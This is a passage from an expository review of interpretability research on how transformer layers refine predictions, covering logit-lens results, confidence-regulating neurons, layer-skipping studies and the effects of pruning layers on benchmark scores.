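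Lioubashevski and colleagues explain this as a series of separate tasks in which the model determines the top token, then switches to the second, and so on. To support this explanation, they trained a classifier to predict, from the hidden state alone, which of five places in the ranking the model was supposedly working on. It was right 91.4% of the time.

But a GPT-2 XL with random weights showed the same ordering more weakly (a coefficient of 0.082), and a classifier trained on its states reached 86.1% with three choices. The researchers conclude that the ordering is inherent in the transformer architecture. A simpler explanation is that it partly follows from how settling is defined. When the tokens in first and second place swap, both places change at that layer, so second place cannot have settled before first. But a swap between second and third place leaves first place unchanged. The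 selection of positions adds to the effect because it requires only first place to settle early.

They also tried to cause the switch. At two nearby positions in the same text, the model's final top token was "artist", but it settled at layer 25 in one case and layer 40 in the other. They copied the state after layer 25 from the position where the token settled early into the next layer at the position where it settled late, and did the same for 200 such pairs. The top token then often settled at once, but it almost never did when the copied state came from before the settling layer. This shows that the copied state contains whatever keeps the token in first place. The result is weak evidence for a signal that one task has ended, because a state that already favours "artist" could have the same effect without one.

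When GPT-2 XL's top token was wrong, its second-ranked token was right 32% of the time if that second token had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17% of the time if it was still changing at the last layer. Lioubashevski and colleagues infer that the model needs layers after the top token has settled to work out a good second choice. The contexts may also differ, since a text with two obvious continuations would make the second token both settle early and be likely to be right.

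*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the lower scores carry information about the input. Three models were shown pictures and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. The final scores of "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that affected the answer, such as how much noise the picture contained. Given more of the top scores, a simple classifier could also recover the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned. The study did not test which layers put this information into the scores.

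### Neurons that change only the confidence

A layer can also change how sure a model is without reordering any tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how some neurons in the last MLP do this. They measure confidence by the entropy of the prediction,

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

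These entropy neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly affect any token's score directly. Weight decay makes large weights costly, so the neurons are probably useful in some other way. Their effect takes three steps:

1. The neuron adds a vector in directions that the unembedding almost ignores. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen of these among its 768 dimensions.
2. The addition makes the whole state longer.
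3. With a longer state, the final normalisation shrinks all the logits by the same factor, as it does for a state with a rogue dimension.

For example, take a state with four coordinates and a vocabulary of A, B and C. The final normalisation divides the state by its root mean square. The unembedding multiplies the first three coordinates by 2.25 to get the three logits, and ignores the fourth. Before the neuron acts, the state is (4, 2, 0.5, 0), with a root mean square of 2.25. The neuron adds (0, 0, 0, 6), which raises the root mean square to 3.75. Every logit is then multiplied by 2.25/3.75, or 0.6:

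| | Logits of A, B and C | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 4, 2, 0.5 | 0.858, 0.116, 0.026 | 0.69 bits |
| With the neuron | 2.4, 1.2, 0.3 | 0.702, 0.212, 0.086 | 1.14 bits |

The ranking is the same in both rows. The KL divergence of the first prediction from the second is 0.13 bits. In GPT-2, two nearly tied tokens could still swap ranks, because the constant vector in the final normalisation does not shrink with the rest.

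The usual calculation of a layer's direct effect misses all of this, because it holds the final normalisation's scale factor fixed. With the factor held at 2.25, the logits in the example would stay at 4, 2 and 0.5. A logit lens without the final normalisation, like the one Geva and colleagues used, would miss it too.

Stolfo and colleagues used this difference to test the mechanism. They replaced a neuron's activity with its average value on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the model's loss changed, first with the scale factor fixed and then with it free to change. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, fixing the factor made no significant difference. For the six entropy neurons they had selected, fixing it made the effect on loss much smaller, and in some cases removed most of it. They found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In Llama 2 7B,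 removing these neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top token.

Lowering confidence hedges against a wrong prediction. In the example, the neuron raises the surprise from 0.22 to 0.51 bits if the next token is A, but lowers it from 5.3 to 3.5 bits if the next token is C. One neuron in GPT-2 Small has the same effect on real text. After the fragment "Mes", the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy", and the neuron reduces the resulting loss. When the model is right, the neuron slightly increases the loss.

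The same neuron is active when a text repeats itself, and repetition usually makes a model very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first half, the entropy of the predictions in the second half fell by up to 70%. When they disabled the attention head that best detected repetition, the neuron became much less active, so its activity depends on computation several layers earlier.

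A related group, called token frequency neurons, moves the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. These neurons change some tokens' scores more than others, so they can alter the ranking. One in Pythia 410M brings the output closer to the token frequencies by lowering the scores of common tokens. This makes sense if the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

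Confidence also changes before the last layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the logit lens to multiple-choice exam questions and measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They grouped the answers by the probability of the chosen option and found the difference between average probability and accuracy in each group. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by group size. If a model gives its answers a probability of 0.9 but 60% of them are right, the error is 0.3.

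In the 32-layer model Phi-2, accuracy on the humanities questions began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. The calibration error kept rising until layer 28 and then fell until the last layer. So the layers after 26 changed the confidence of the decoded answers while accuracy stayed about the same. Steady accuracy doesn't prove that each answer had settled, since some may have become right while others became wrong. The temporary overconfidence also appeared only in predictions decoded from intermediate layers, which the model never outputs. Still, the pattern fits the view of Csordás and colleagues that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B refines the current prediction.

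### Sharpening and suppression in the last layers

Some late neurons lower the scores of particular tokens. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, classified neurons in several model families by how their output vectors change token scores. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of such a set. Prediction neurons start to appear about halfway through the models and are most common at about 85% of the depth. In the last layers, suppression neurons outnumber them.

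The KL divergence between the decoded and final predictions keeps falling in these layers, in some models faster than before. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening, and propose that the model is removing features that are no longer needed and would otherwise add noise to the prediction. In some Pythia models, however, the entropy of the decoded prediction sometimes rises in the last layers, so the prediction gets flatter rather than sharper. Suppression could cause either result, because it sharpens the distribution when it lowers the runners-up and flattens it when it lowers the leading token.

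The activity of suppression neurons reflects the next word. A classifier using only one such neuron in GPT-2 XL could tell whether the next token would end in "-ing" about as well as the model itself. But Lad and colleagues identified the neurons from their weights and did not switch them off as a group, so the link between these neurons and the late change in the prediction is a correlation. In a separate effect, late layers can counteract the removal of an earlier layer.

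Late layers may lower the score of a right token as well as a wrong one. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that this is why language models are bad at counting letters. They tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", where the answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen 2.5 3B nearly always answered "1".

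The models' states nevertheless contained the right count. At the last token of the word, a linear classifier trained on the states recovered the count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words the model answered wrongly. The classifier was less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information was lost between the two positions, before any suppression in the last layers.

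To locate the suppression, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers per model and measured

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

In Qwen 2.5 3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last layer's MLP, 9 points at the last layer's attention and 8 points at the last layer's MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the late growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP.

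The gap between the wrong top answer and the correct one can grow even when the correct answer gains probability. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.10 before the last layer and the correct "2" has 0.08, with the rest spread over tokens that aren't numbers. If the last layer raises these to 0.50 and 0.40, the gap grows from 2 to 10 percentage points, although "2" is now five times as probable and its ratio to "1" is unchanged. Because the sample contains only wrong answers, the gap must be positive at the end, and any late sharpening will tend to increase it.

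Activation patching provides better evidence for suppression because Datta and colleagues measured its effects as differences between logits, which do not grow just because numbers become more probable overall. They ran the model on an altered prompt but replaced one attention head's output with its output from the original prompt, for which the model preferred the right count. For most heads this made little difference. For one late head in Qwen 2.5 3B, it moved the model *away* from the right count, by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs. This supports suppression by one component, but the effect is too small to explain why the model counts so badly.

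The classifier's success also doesn't mean that the correct answer ever ranked first in the decoded output. If "1" already ranked first, it could have settled early, and the suppression would only change the probabilities below it. If the correct answer ranks first until the last layer and then loses that place, the prediction settles at the last layer, so no layers come after settling. Phi-4-Reasoning, which loses correct answers about family relations in its late layers, is a clearer case of a correct answer losing first place.

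### Sampling and always taking the top word

Whether these late changes matter depends on how one uses the prediction, and no single measure detects all of them. The table compares the decoded prediction before and after a layer:

| What the layer does | Top token | Ranks below the top | KL divergence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges the probabilities of two runners-up | Misses it | Show it | Shows it | Misses it |
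| Shrinks all logits by the same factor | Misses it | Miss it | Shows it | Shows it |
| Lowers a correct answer that is not in first place | Misses it | Show it only if another token overtakes | Shows it | Usually shows it |
| Takes first place from a correct answer | Shows it | Show it | Shows it | Can miss it |

For example, if the probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the entropy stays the same, but the KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.06 bits. The KL divergence is above zero for every change in the table.

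A model that always outputs its top token produces the same next word in the first three cases. If it samples, picking the next token at random according to the probabilities, all four cases can change what it writes. In the earlier example, the model would pick something other than A 30% of the time with the entropy neuron and 14% of the time without it.

Many systems restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. In top-p sampling, the system samples from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 0.8, the set contains only A when the neuron is absent, so the model always outputs A. When the neuron is present, A's probability is below 0.8, so the set also includes B, and the model outputs B 23% of the time. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of top tokens, so the order of the runners-up determines which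 of them remain available.

Lioubashevski and colleagues point out that studies of layer removal often check only whether the top token is still correct. This check can make a layer look redundant even when the model needs it for the rest of the distribution. In their own method for stopping early, they took the prediction from an early layer but still computed the remaining layers, so that later positions had their usual input. The result therefore doesn't show how skipping those layers would affect later predictions.

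No later layer's attention can read what the last layer adds. So if a model always outputs its top token, an entropy neuron in the last layer that leaves this token in place has no effect on the text. Layers between the settling layer and the last one can still affect the text, because later positions can use what they add.

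## Skipping single layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues skipped the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, one at a time and measured what changed. They conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the current prediction and that the model underuses its depth. Their evidence for that view is the strongest because several measurements change at about the same point, near the middle of the network. But they also found that late layers matter about as much to the output as other layers do.

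Most of the results come from ten randomly chosen problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers chose mathematics because earlier studies had found that model performance drops most on mathematics when layers are missing.

### What each layer adds

Two of the measurements only require running the model normally. With a and m for what a layer's attention and MLP add, and ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector, they are

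relative contribution = ‖a + m‖ / ‖h(l)‖

cosine = (a + m) · h(l) / ( ‖a + m‖ ‖h(l)‖ )

An addition of length 3 has a relative contribution of 0.3 if the state has length 10, and 0.03 if it has length 100. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative contribution stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers.

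The cosine is positive if the addition points along the existing state, negative if it points against it, and zero if the two are at right angles. Csordás and colleagues interpret these cases as strengthening existing features, erasing them and writing new ones, respectively. In Llama 3.1 70B the cosine starts near zero, is mostly positive for a few layers and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It switches sharply to positive around the middle, where the relative contribution drops.

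The interpretation has limits. The researchers point out that a layer that erases one feature while writing another will seem only to erase. Positive values are also a problem, because an addition exactly along the state would make it longer without changing its direction. Every later layer and the output step normalise their input, so such an addition would have almost no effect. Any refinement of the prediction must come from the part of the addition at right angles to the state, which the cosine leaves out.

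The two changes in the middle are also connected, because the switch from erasing to strengthening can by itself cause much of the drop in relative contribution. If r is the relative contribution and c the cosine, a layer multiplies the squared length of the state by 1 + 2rc + r². With r = 0.3 and c = −0.15, this factor is 1, so the length stays the same. If c then switches to +0.15 while the additions keep their absolute size, after eight more layers the state is 1.63 times as long and the relative contribution has fallen from 0.30 to 0.18.

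### What changes when one layer is missing

After skipping layer s, Csordás and colleagues compare what a later layer l adds with what it adds in the normal run:

influence of s on l = ‖F(h(l)) − F(h′(l))‖ / ‖F(h(l))‖

Here F(h(l)) is again what layer l adds, and h′ is the state in the run without layer s. For the output, they measure ‖y − y′‖, where y and y′ list the probabilities of all tokens in the normal and altered runs. In both cases they report the largest value over all positions and problems, because a deep computation might need some late layers only occasionally.

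Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it little. Skipping a late layer still affected the output about as much as skipping an early one, except at later token positions, where it had less effect.

A small example shows how layers can be important without influencing each other. Suppose a model must choose between two tokens, and halfway through the network the correct one trails by 2 logits. Five late layers then each raise its logit by 1 relative to the other token's, using only information already present at the halfway point. The correct token ends 3 logits ahead, with a probability of 0.95. Skipping any one of the five layers leaves it 2 logits ahead, with a probability of 0.88, and the other four layers still add 1 each. Csordás and colleagues propose that the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B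 similarly do important but mostly independent work on the current prediction.

These scores are maxima, so if a late layer's largest influence on its successors is small, its typical influence must be small too, at least on these ten problems. The finding about the output is weaker, because a layer that changes the output greatly at one position in a thousand gets the same score as a layer that does so everywhere. Late layers may therefore equal early ones at their most important positions and still matter less on average. In Pythia 6.9B, where Belrose and colleagues measured average performance, only deleting the first layer did noticeable harm.

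Comparing early with late layers is also slightly unfair, because the effect of skipping layer 10 can build up over 70 later layers and the effect of skipping layer 70 over only 10. It is fairer to compare pairs of layers that are equally far apart, or to prevent the build-up. The researchers prevented it in another test by subtracting what one layer had added from a later layer's input, without letting the change spread through the layers in between. In a few pairs, some of them far apart, the earlier layer had an unusually large effect on the later one. These pairs may be part of mechanisms like induction heads.

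The results are shown as shades on a colour scale from 0 to 1, so it is somewhat unclear how weakly late layers influence each other. Kim and Lim measured nearly the same thing with a ratio for neighbouring layers, which averaged more than a half in every model they tested. Those averages include early layers, so they don't contradict the finding that influence among late layers is weak, but they make it unlikely that strong dependence between layers is rare in general.

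### The logit lens in the same model

Csordás and colleagues also decoded the state after each layer with the logit lens. The KL divergence from the final output begins to fall around the middle of the network, where the overlap between the top five decoded tokens and the top five final tokens begins to rise sharply. They take this to confirm that the second half refines the prediction.

The layers in the first half of the model have the most influence on what later layers compute, even though they hardly bring the decoded prediction closer to the final one. Someone who relied on the lens alone might mistake them for the idle layers. Layer 1 of the two-coordinate example behaves the same way, but here the pattern covers about half of a large model.

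### Important and seemingly wasteful

Csordás and colleagues call the late layers' work important, but also write that using half the model for it "seems wasteful". The work is important because the predicted probabilities would be noticeably different without it, but it seems wasteful compared with what the same layers might do instead, such as combining intermediate results into new ones. The researchers argue that closely matching the real distribution of words is useful for language modelling, but that most practical tasks depend only on the few most probable tokens.

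The output measure can't show whether late layers affect those few tokens. If skipping a layer lowers the top token's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 and raises one other token's by the same amount, ‖y − y′‖ has a large value of 0.57, even though the top token stays the same. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and skipping a layer swaps them, the value is only 0.03.

Other evidence suggests that the late layers matter for correct answers too. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, the same set of problems, depends strongly on middle and deep layers. It also finds that how important a layer appears varies greatly with the scoring method. A math solution runs to many tokens, and one wrong digit can spoil it, so skipping a layer can lower accuracy even if that layer rarely changes the top token.

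Ten mathematics problems are also weak evidence about other tasks. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed layer 14 of OLMo, accuracy fell by about 41% on a set of mathematics questions and by about 1% on a set of programming questions. Removing layer 23 of another open model, Mistral, raised accuracy on the mathematics questions by about 25% and lowered it on the programming questions by about 6%. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) accordingly argues that redundancy depends on the data and the measure of damage as well as on the model.

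### What a deeper model does with its extra layers

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open models and found that deeper models generally perform better, even after allowing for width. The extra layers might carry out new kinds of computation, or they might divide the same computation into smaller steps.

To find out, the researchers compared two models that share a vocabulary, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map f to predict the large model's state from the small model's state on the same text, and measured

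error = ‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. If the large model did something new in its additional layers, the small model's states should have predicted those layers badly. The researchers conclude that the deeper model is more likely a stretched version of the shallower one.

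This result is suggestive, but it comes from a single pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. It also shows only which layers match best. Both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the same text, so we would expect their layers to correspond in order to some extent. Any new computation could be in the part of the large model's state that no map predicts. That part could be small in length but still important, since the error measure, like the regression of Yom Din and colleagues, gives most weight to the coordinates that vary most.

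Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose an explanation for what the smaller steps achieve. In the Pythia models, the angle by which a middle layer turns the state shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Neighbouring layers' additions mostly point in dissimilar directions, which is evidence against the layers following one smooth path in finer steps. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that many layers act as similar estimators whose errors partly cancel. From about 200 results for the Chinchilla models, they estimate that the part of the loss that depends on depth is roughly inversely proportional to it, so doubling the number of layers would roughly halve that part. On this account, removing one of these layers does little harm, although each makes the average more accurate. The explanation applies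 only to the middle layers, because the first and last layers turn the state by large angles in both shallow and deep models.

A more controlled comparison comes from Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*. They trained models that differed only in the number of layers, then replaced each layer in turn with the linear map that best imitates it. They count a layer as effective if the replacement raises the loss by more than 10%:

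| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Other layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

(Elsewhere the paper reports that 75% of the 12-layer model's layers are effective, which would be nine layers.) Deeper models have more effective layers and make better predictions, but a larger share of their layers falls below the threshold.

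That threshold is high. Loss is normally the logarithm of perplexity, so a 9% rise in loss would take the 32-layer model's perplexity from 13.5 to about 17. A layer with that effect would count as ineffective, even though the change is far larger than the entire gain from 12 layers to 32. A layer can also do necessary work that is linear, in which case the replacement does no damage.

Adding layers can still help in much deeper models. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that models of the usual design averaged 54.3 points over 14 benchmarks with 512 layers and 57.9 with 1,024, though the deeper model also had more parameters. At 3 billion parameters each, a narrow model with 512 layers and a wide one with 128 had almost the same average, but the deeper one did better on harder reasoning tests such as GSM8K.

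### How much of the transition comes from the measurements

The state in an ordinary transformer tends to get longer with depth, which reduces the relative contribution of late layers whatever they compute. If every layer's addition has length 1 and is at right angles to the state, the state has length √l after l layers. Each layer's relative contribution is then about 0.22 after 20 layers, 0.16 after 40 and 0.13 after 60. Late layers could compensate by adding longer vectors, but they would need larger weights, which weight decay discourages. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this. This growth would cause a gradual decline, but they found a sharp drop, so it can explain only part of the result.

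Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that the state's growth weakens late layers, because each layer receives a normalised input and so can't adjust the size of its addition to the length of the state. They built a network that scales each addition to the state's current length and removes the part of the addition parallel to the state. This evened out the layers' contributions and lowered the training loss, most of all in the deepest models. The small relative contribution of late layers is therefore partly a handicap, and doesn't imply that the model has nothing left to compute.

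Similarity between states needs the same caution. In Llama 3.1 70B the states before and after a layer often have a cosine similarity close to 1. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show how misleading such figures can be. Their effective depth equals 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, each layer's pairing with itself included. It ranges from 1, if all states are alike, to the number of layers, if no two have anything in common. Now suppose that every layer adds something completely new. The state after 40 layers still contains half of what the state after 80 layers contains, and their similarity is 40/80. The effective depth of a model with L layers is then

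2L / (L + 1)

which is below 2 however many layers there are. For an 80-layer model it is 1.98. Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen 3.5 family, and fifteen came out lower still, mainly because their layers' additions are correlated. They warn against concluding from this that the models waste their depth.

The logit lens may exaggerate the transition for a different reason, since the divergence could start to fall merely because the unembedding can now decode the state. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, the lens began to decode family relations about two-thirds of the way through the network. The depth varied between model families of similar design, with Phi-4 among the earliest and the Qwen 2.5 models the latest. Training all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task made the lens work much earlier, so this depth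 depends partly on training.

A tuned lens would be a useful check. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) used one to repeat the main experiments on seven families of protein models, which predict amino acids instead of words. In most families, skipping late layers again had little effect on later computation. But in ESM2, the family the paper examines most closely, the divergence fell slowly over the whole network, without a sharp transition. Protein models are too different from Llama for these results to establish what a tuned lens would show there. Pettyjohn and colleagues have already fitted lenses to Llama 3.3 70B, so it looks feasible to run the same check on a close relative of the original model.

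This weakens the claim that all the measurements independently show the same transition, but it doesn't affect the skipping results, which don't depend on a lens.

### Newer models and other ways of training

Hu and colleagues repeated the measurements on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and again found a switch from erasing to strengthening and a weaker influence of late layers. In the 64-layer base model on GSM8K, the cosine turned positive at layer 46, well before the divergence reached half its maximum (layer 57) and the overlap of the top five tokens first exceeded 30% (layer 59). These thresholds mark how far a change has progressed, whereas Csordás and colleagues looked for its start, so the gap is not a contradiction. But the "middle" of the transition does depend on the measure. It also depends on the model, as the cosine turned positive at 43% of the depth in the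 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and at 73% in the 64-layer one.

Csordás and colleagues found an exception to the general pattern of an active first half and a less active second half. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contributed less than the late ones. The early layers seemed to work independently, collecting information that the model began to combine across positions only around layer 40. The late layers still had a weak effect on later positions.

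Training can affect which layers change a prediction, even when the model's design stays the same. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models with models that start shallow and gain copies of their middle layers during training. They used a tuned lens to measure accuracy at each layer on a task that requires tracking the values of variables. The ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. All the models had practically the same loss on ordinary text, but the grown models solved 16% and 19% of a set of math word problems, compared with 14% for the ordinary model.

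Because the tuned lens corrects for differences in coordinates, the early plateau in the ordinary model is unlikely to be just an artifact of the logit lens. The comparison also indicates that a standard transformer could use its late layers more. Kapl and colleagues also tested limiting the growth of the state by scaling down each layer's normalised input. This did not make the model use its late layers more, which suggests that growth is not the only cause of their weak role.

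Some recent models no longer keep a plain running sum of layer outputs. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives each layer a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, grouped into blocks, and computes new weights for every token. A layer's share of that sum can differ between later layers, so its relative contribution and its cosine with the stream don't have single values.

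## Removing blocks of layers, and how the remaining layers compensate

A model may work without any single layer and still fail when many are missing. Researchers who want smaller, faster models have tested this by deleting whole blocks of layers, partly because of results from the lenses. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) argue that deleting a layer should do little harm if the state barely changes across it. They cite the logit lens and the tuned lens as strong signs that states change slowly from layer to layer. Their experiments therefore come close to testing whether a model can work without the layers that hardly change its decoded prediction.

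### Choosing the layers to delete

To delete n layers, Gromov and colleagues look for n neighbouring layers whose combined effect turns the state the least. They measure the angle between the vector that enters the block and the vector that leaves it, as a fraction of 180 degrees:

d = (1/π) arccos( h(l) · h(l+n) / ( ‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+n)‖ ) )

For vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8, d is about 0.2. The researchers measure d at the last position of each text, because only that position can draw on the whole text, and average it over many texts. They delete the block with the smallest d and connect its input directly to the next remaining layer. They then briefly train the model to repair it, which they call healing. This training uses 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text and adjusts only a small set of added weights.

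The experiments covered seven models with 32 to 80 layers. As more layers were removed, accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed nearly flat up to a threshold, then dropped to the 25% expected from guessing. The threshold was 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Llama 2 70B, for example, could lose nearly half of its 80 layers with little loss of accuracy.

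In Llama 2 70B, deleting any number of layers lowered accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning in which the model picks the best ending for a passage. The loss on ordinary text also rose steadily as more layers were deleted, though only slowly after repair training. It kept rising at the same slow rate past the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed, so a model can lose its exam knowledge and still predict text almost as well on average. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers store knowledge and the deeper ones do more complicated computations, such as reasoning.

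Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer separately. Their measure, Block Influence, is

BI(l) = 1 − average cosine similarity of h(l) and h(l+1)

where the average runs over all positions in a sample of text. They delete the layers with the lowest scores, which need not be neighbours, and do no repair training. The table compares MMLU with XSum, where the model has to write a summary of a news article:

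| Model | Parameters removed | MMLU before | MMLU after | XSum before | XSum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 45.4 | 44.0 | 19.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6% | 55.0 | 54.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 24.2% | 53.9 | 45.8 | 20.8 | 0.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 24.7% | 59.5 | 52.1 | 25.0 | 15.1 |

Men and colleagues report that the smaller Llama model kept 86% of its performance after layers were removed. That figure is an average over 13 tests, so it doesn't show that the model could no longer write a summary. Elsewhere, the paper gives a score of 52.2 for Llama 2 13B on MMLU after removal.

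### What breaks in newer models

Later studies have concentrated on tasks where a model must write a long answer. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which can reason in writing before it answers, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, with a limit of between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The complete model became more accurate as this limit rose, and so did the model with one layer removed. With two or three layers removed, accuracy fell sharply and extra reasoning brought little improvement. A smaller model, s1.1-7B, lost much of the benefit of longer reasoning when only one layer was removed.

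The shortened models often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues count an output as a loop if some sequence of 30 tokens occurs in it at least ten times. Loops made up 10% of the complete Qwen3-8B's outputs, 40% after they removed one layer by the ShortGPT rule, and 100% after they removed two.

Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops but didn't restore accuracy. One problem takes the smallest prime p for which p² divides n⁴ + 1 for some positive integer n, and asks for the smallest such n. The right answer is 110, with p = 17. With one layer removed, s1.1-7B found 17 but then repeated "17 divides 83521-17" over and over. After fine-tuning, it no longer repeated itself, but it chose p = 11 because it calculated the remainder of 625 divided by 11 as 10 instead of 9, and it answered 5.

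Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, used a more favourable form of repair. They fine-tuned each shortened model on the complete model's solutions to training problems from the same collection as the test. On GSM8K, removing layers reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score from 79.3% to 0.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 51.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from 89.4% to 2.1%, then rose to 65.2% after fine-tuning.

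Some of the lost ability was basic arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues gave the models questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. With a quarter of the layers removed, average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning raised it to 51.1%. Because only the first token was checked, errors that build up over a long answer can't explain this loss. In a word problem, one shortened model calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

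More repair training might close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues examined Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After they fine-tuned it, the model solved 23.9% of the GSM8K problems. But Minitron's developers reported stronger results after further training on mathematics and code, so the model could still recover more after the 94 billion tokens.

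### Why a multiple-choice score can survive

The usual multiple-choice test doesn't require the model to write anything. The tester reads off the probability of each option and counts the most probable one as the answer. For options A and B,

p(A) / p(B) = e^(z(A) − z(B))

where z is a token's logit. The score therefore depends only on the differences between the options' logits. Deleting layers can change the logits of all other tokens by any amount without affecting it. In the following example, the deletion raises the logit of "The" from 2 to 7 and leaves the options alone:

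| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 5 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.12 |
| B | 3 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.02 |
| C | 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.01 |
| D | 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.01 |
| "The" | 2 | 0.04 | 7 | 0.86 |

The KL divergence between the two predictions is 2.5 bits, and a model that writes its most probable token would now begin with "The". The multiple-choice test still counts the answer as correct.

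Men and colleagues found something similar in a compressed version of Llama 2 7B. When they removed 5 of its 32 layers, MMLU accuracy stayed at 43.17%, but perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42, an increase of about half a bit in the average surprisal per token.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral 7B, without repair training:

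| | Complete model | Eight attention layers removed | Eight MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

They show that for small changes Δz in the logits, the divergence in bits is approximately

D(p‖q) ≈ Var(Δz) / (2 ln 2)

where the variance weights each token by its original probability, so shifts among the probable tokens count most. In a Qwen model with eight attention layers removed, He and colleagues found large changes among the most probable tokens. The option letters were usually not among these, and their order relative to each other often stayed the same. The researchers also stress that the logits before and after removal have a high cosine similarity, and that the softmax then amplifies the remaining difference. But cosine similarity gives equal weight to every token in a vocabulary of over 100,000, nearly all of them irrelevant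 at any given position, so it can stay high while the few tokens that matter change places.

The best evidence that scoring makes the difference comes from an experiment that scored the same MMLU questions in two ways. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy. When scoring compared the probabilities of the options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also substantially reduced accuracy.

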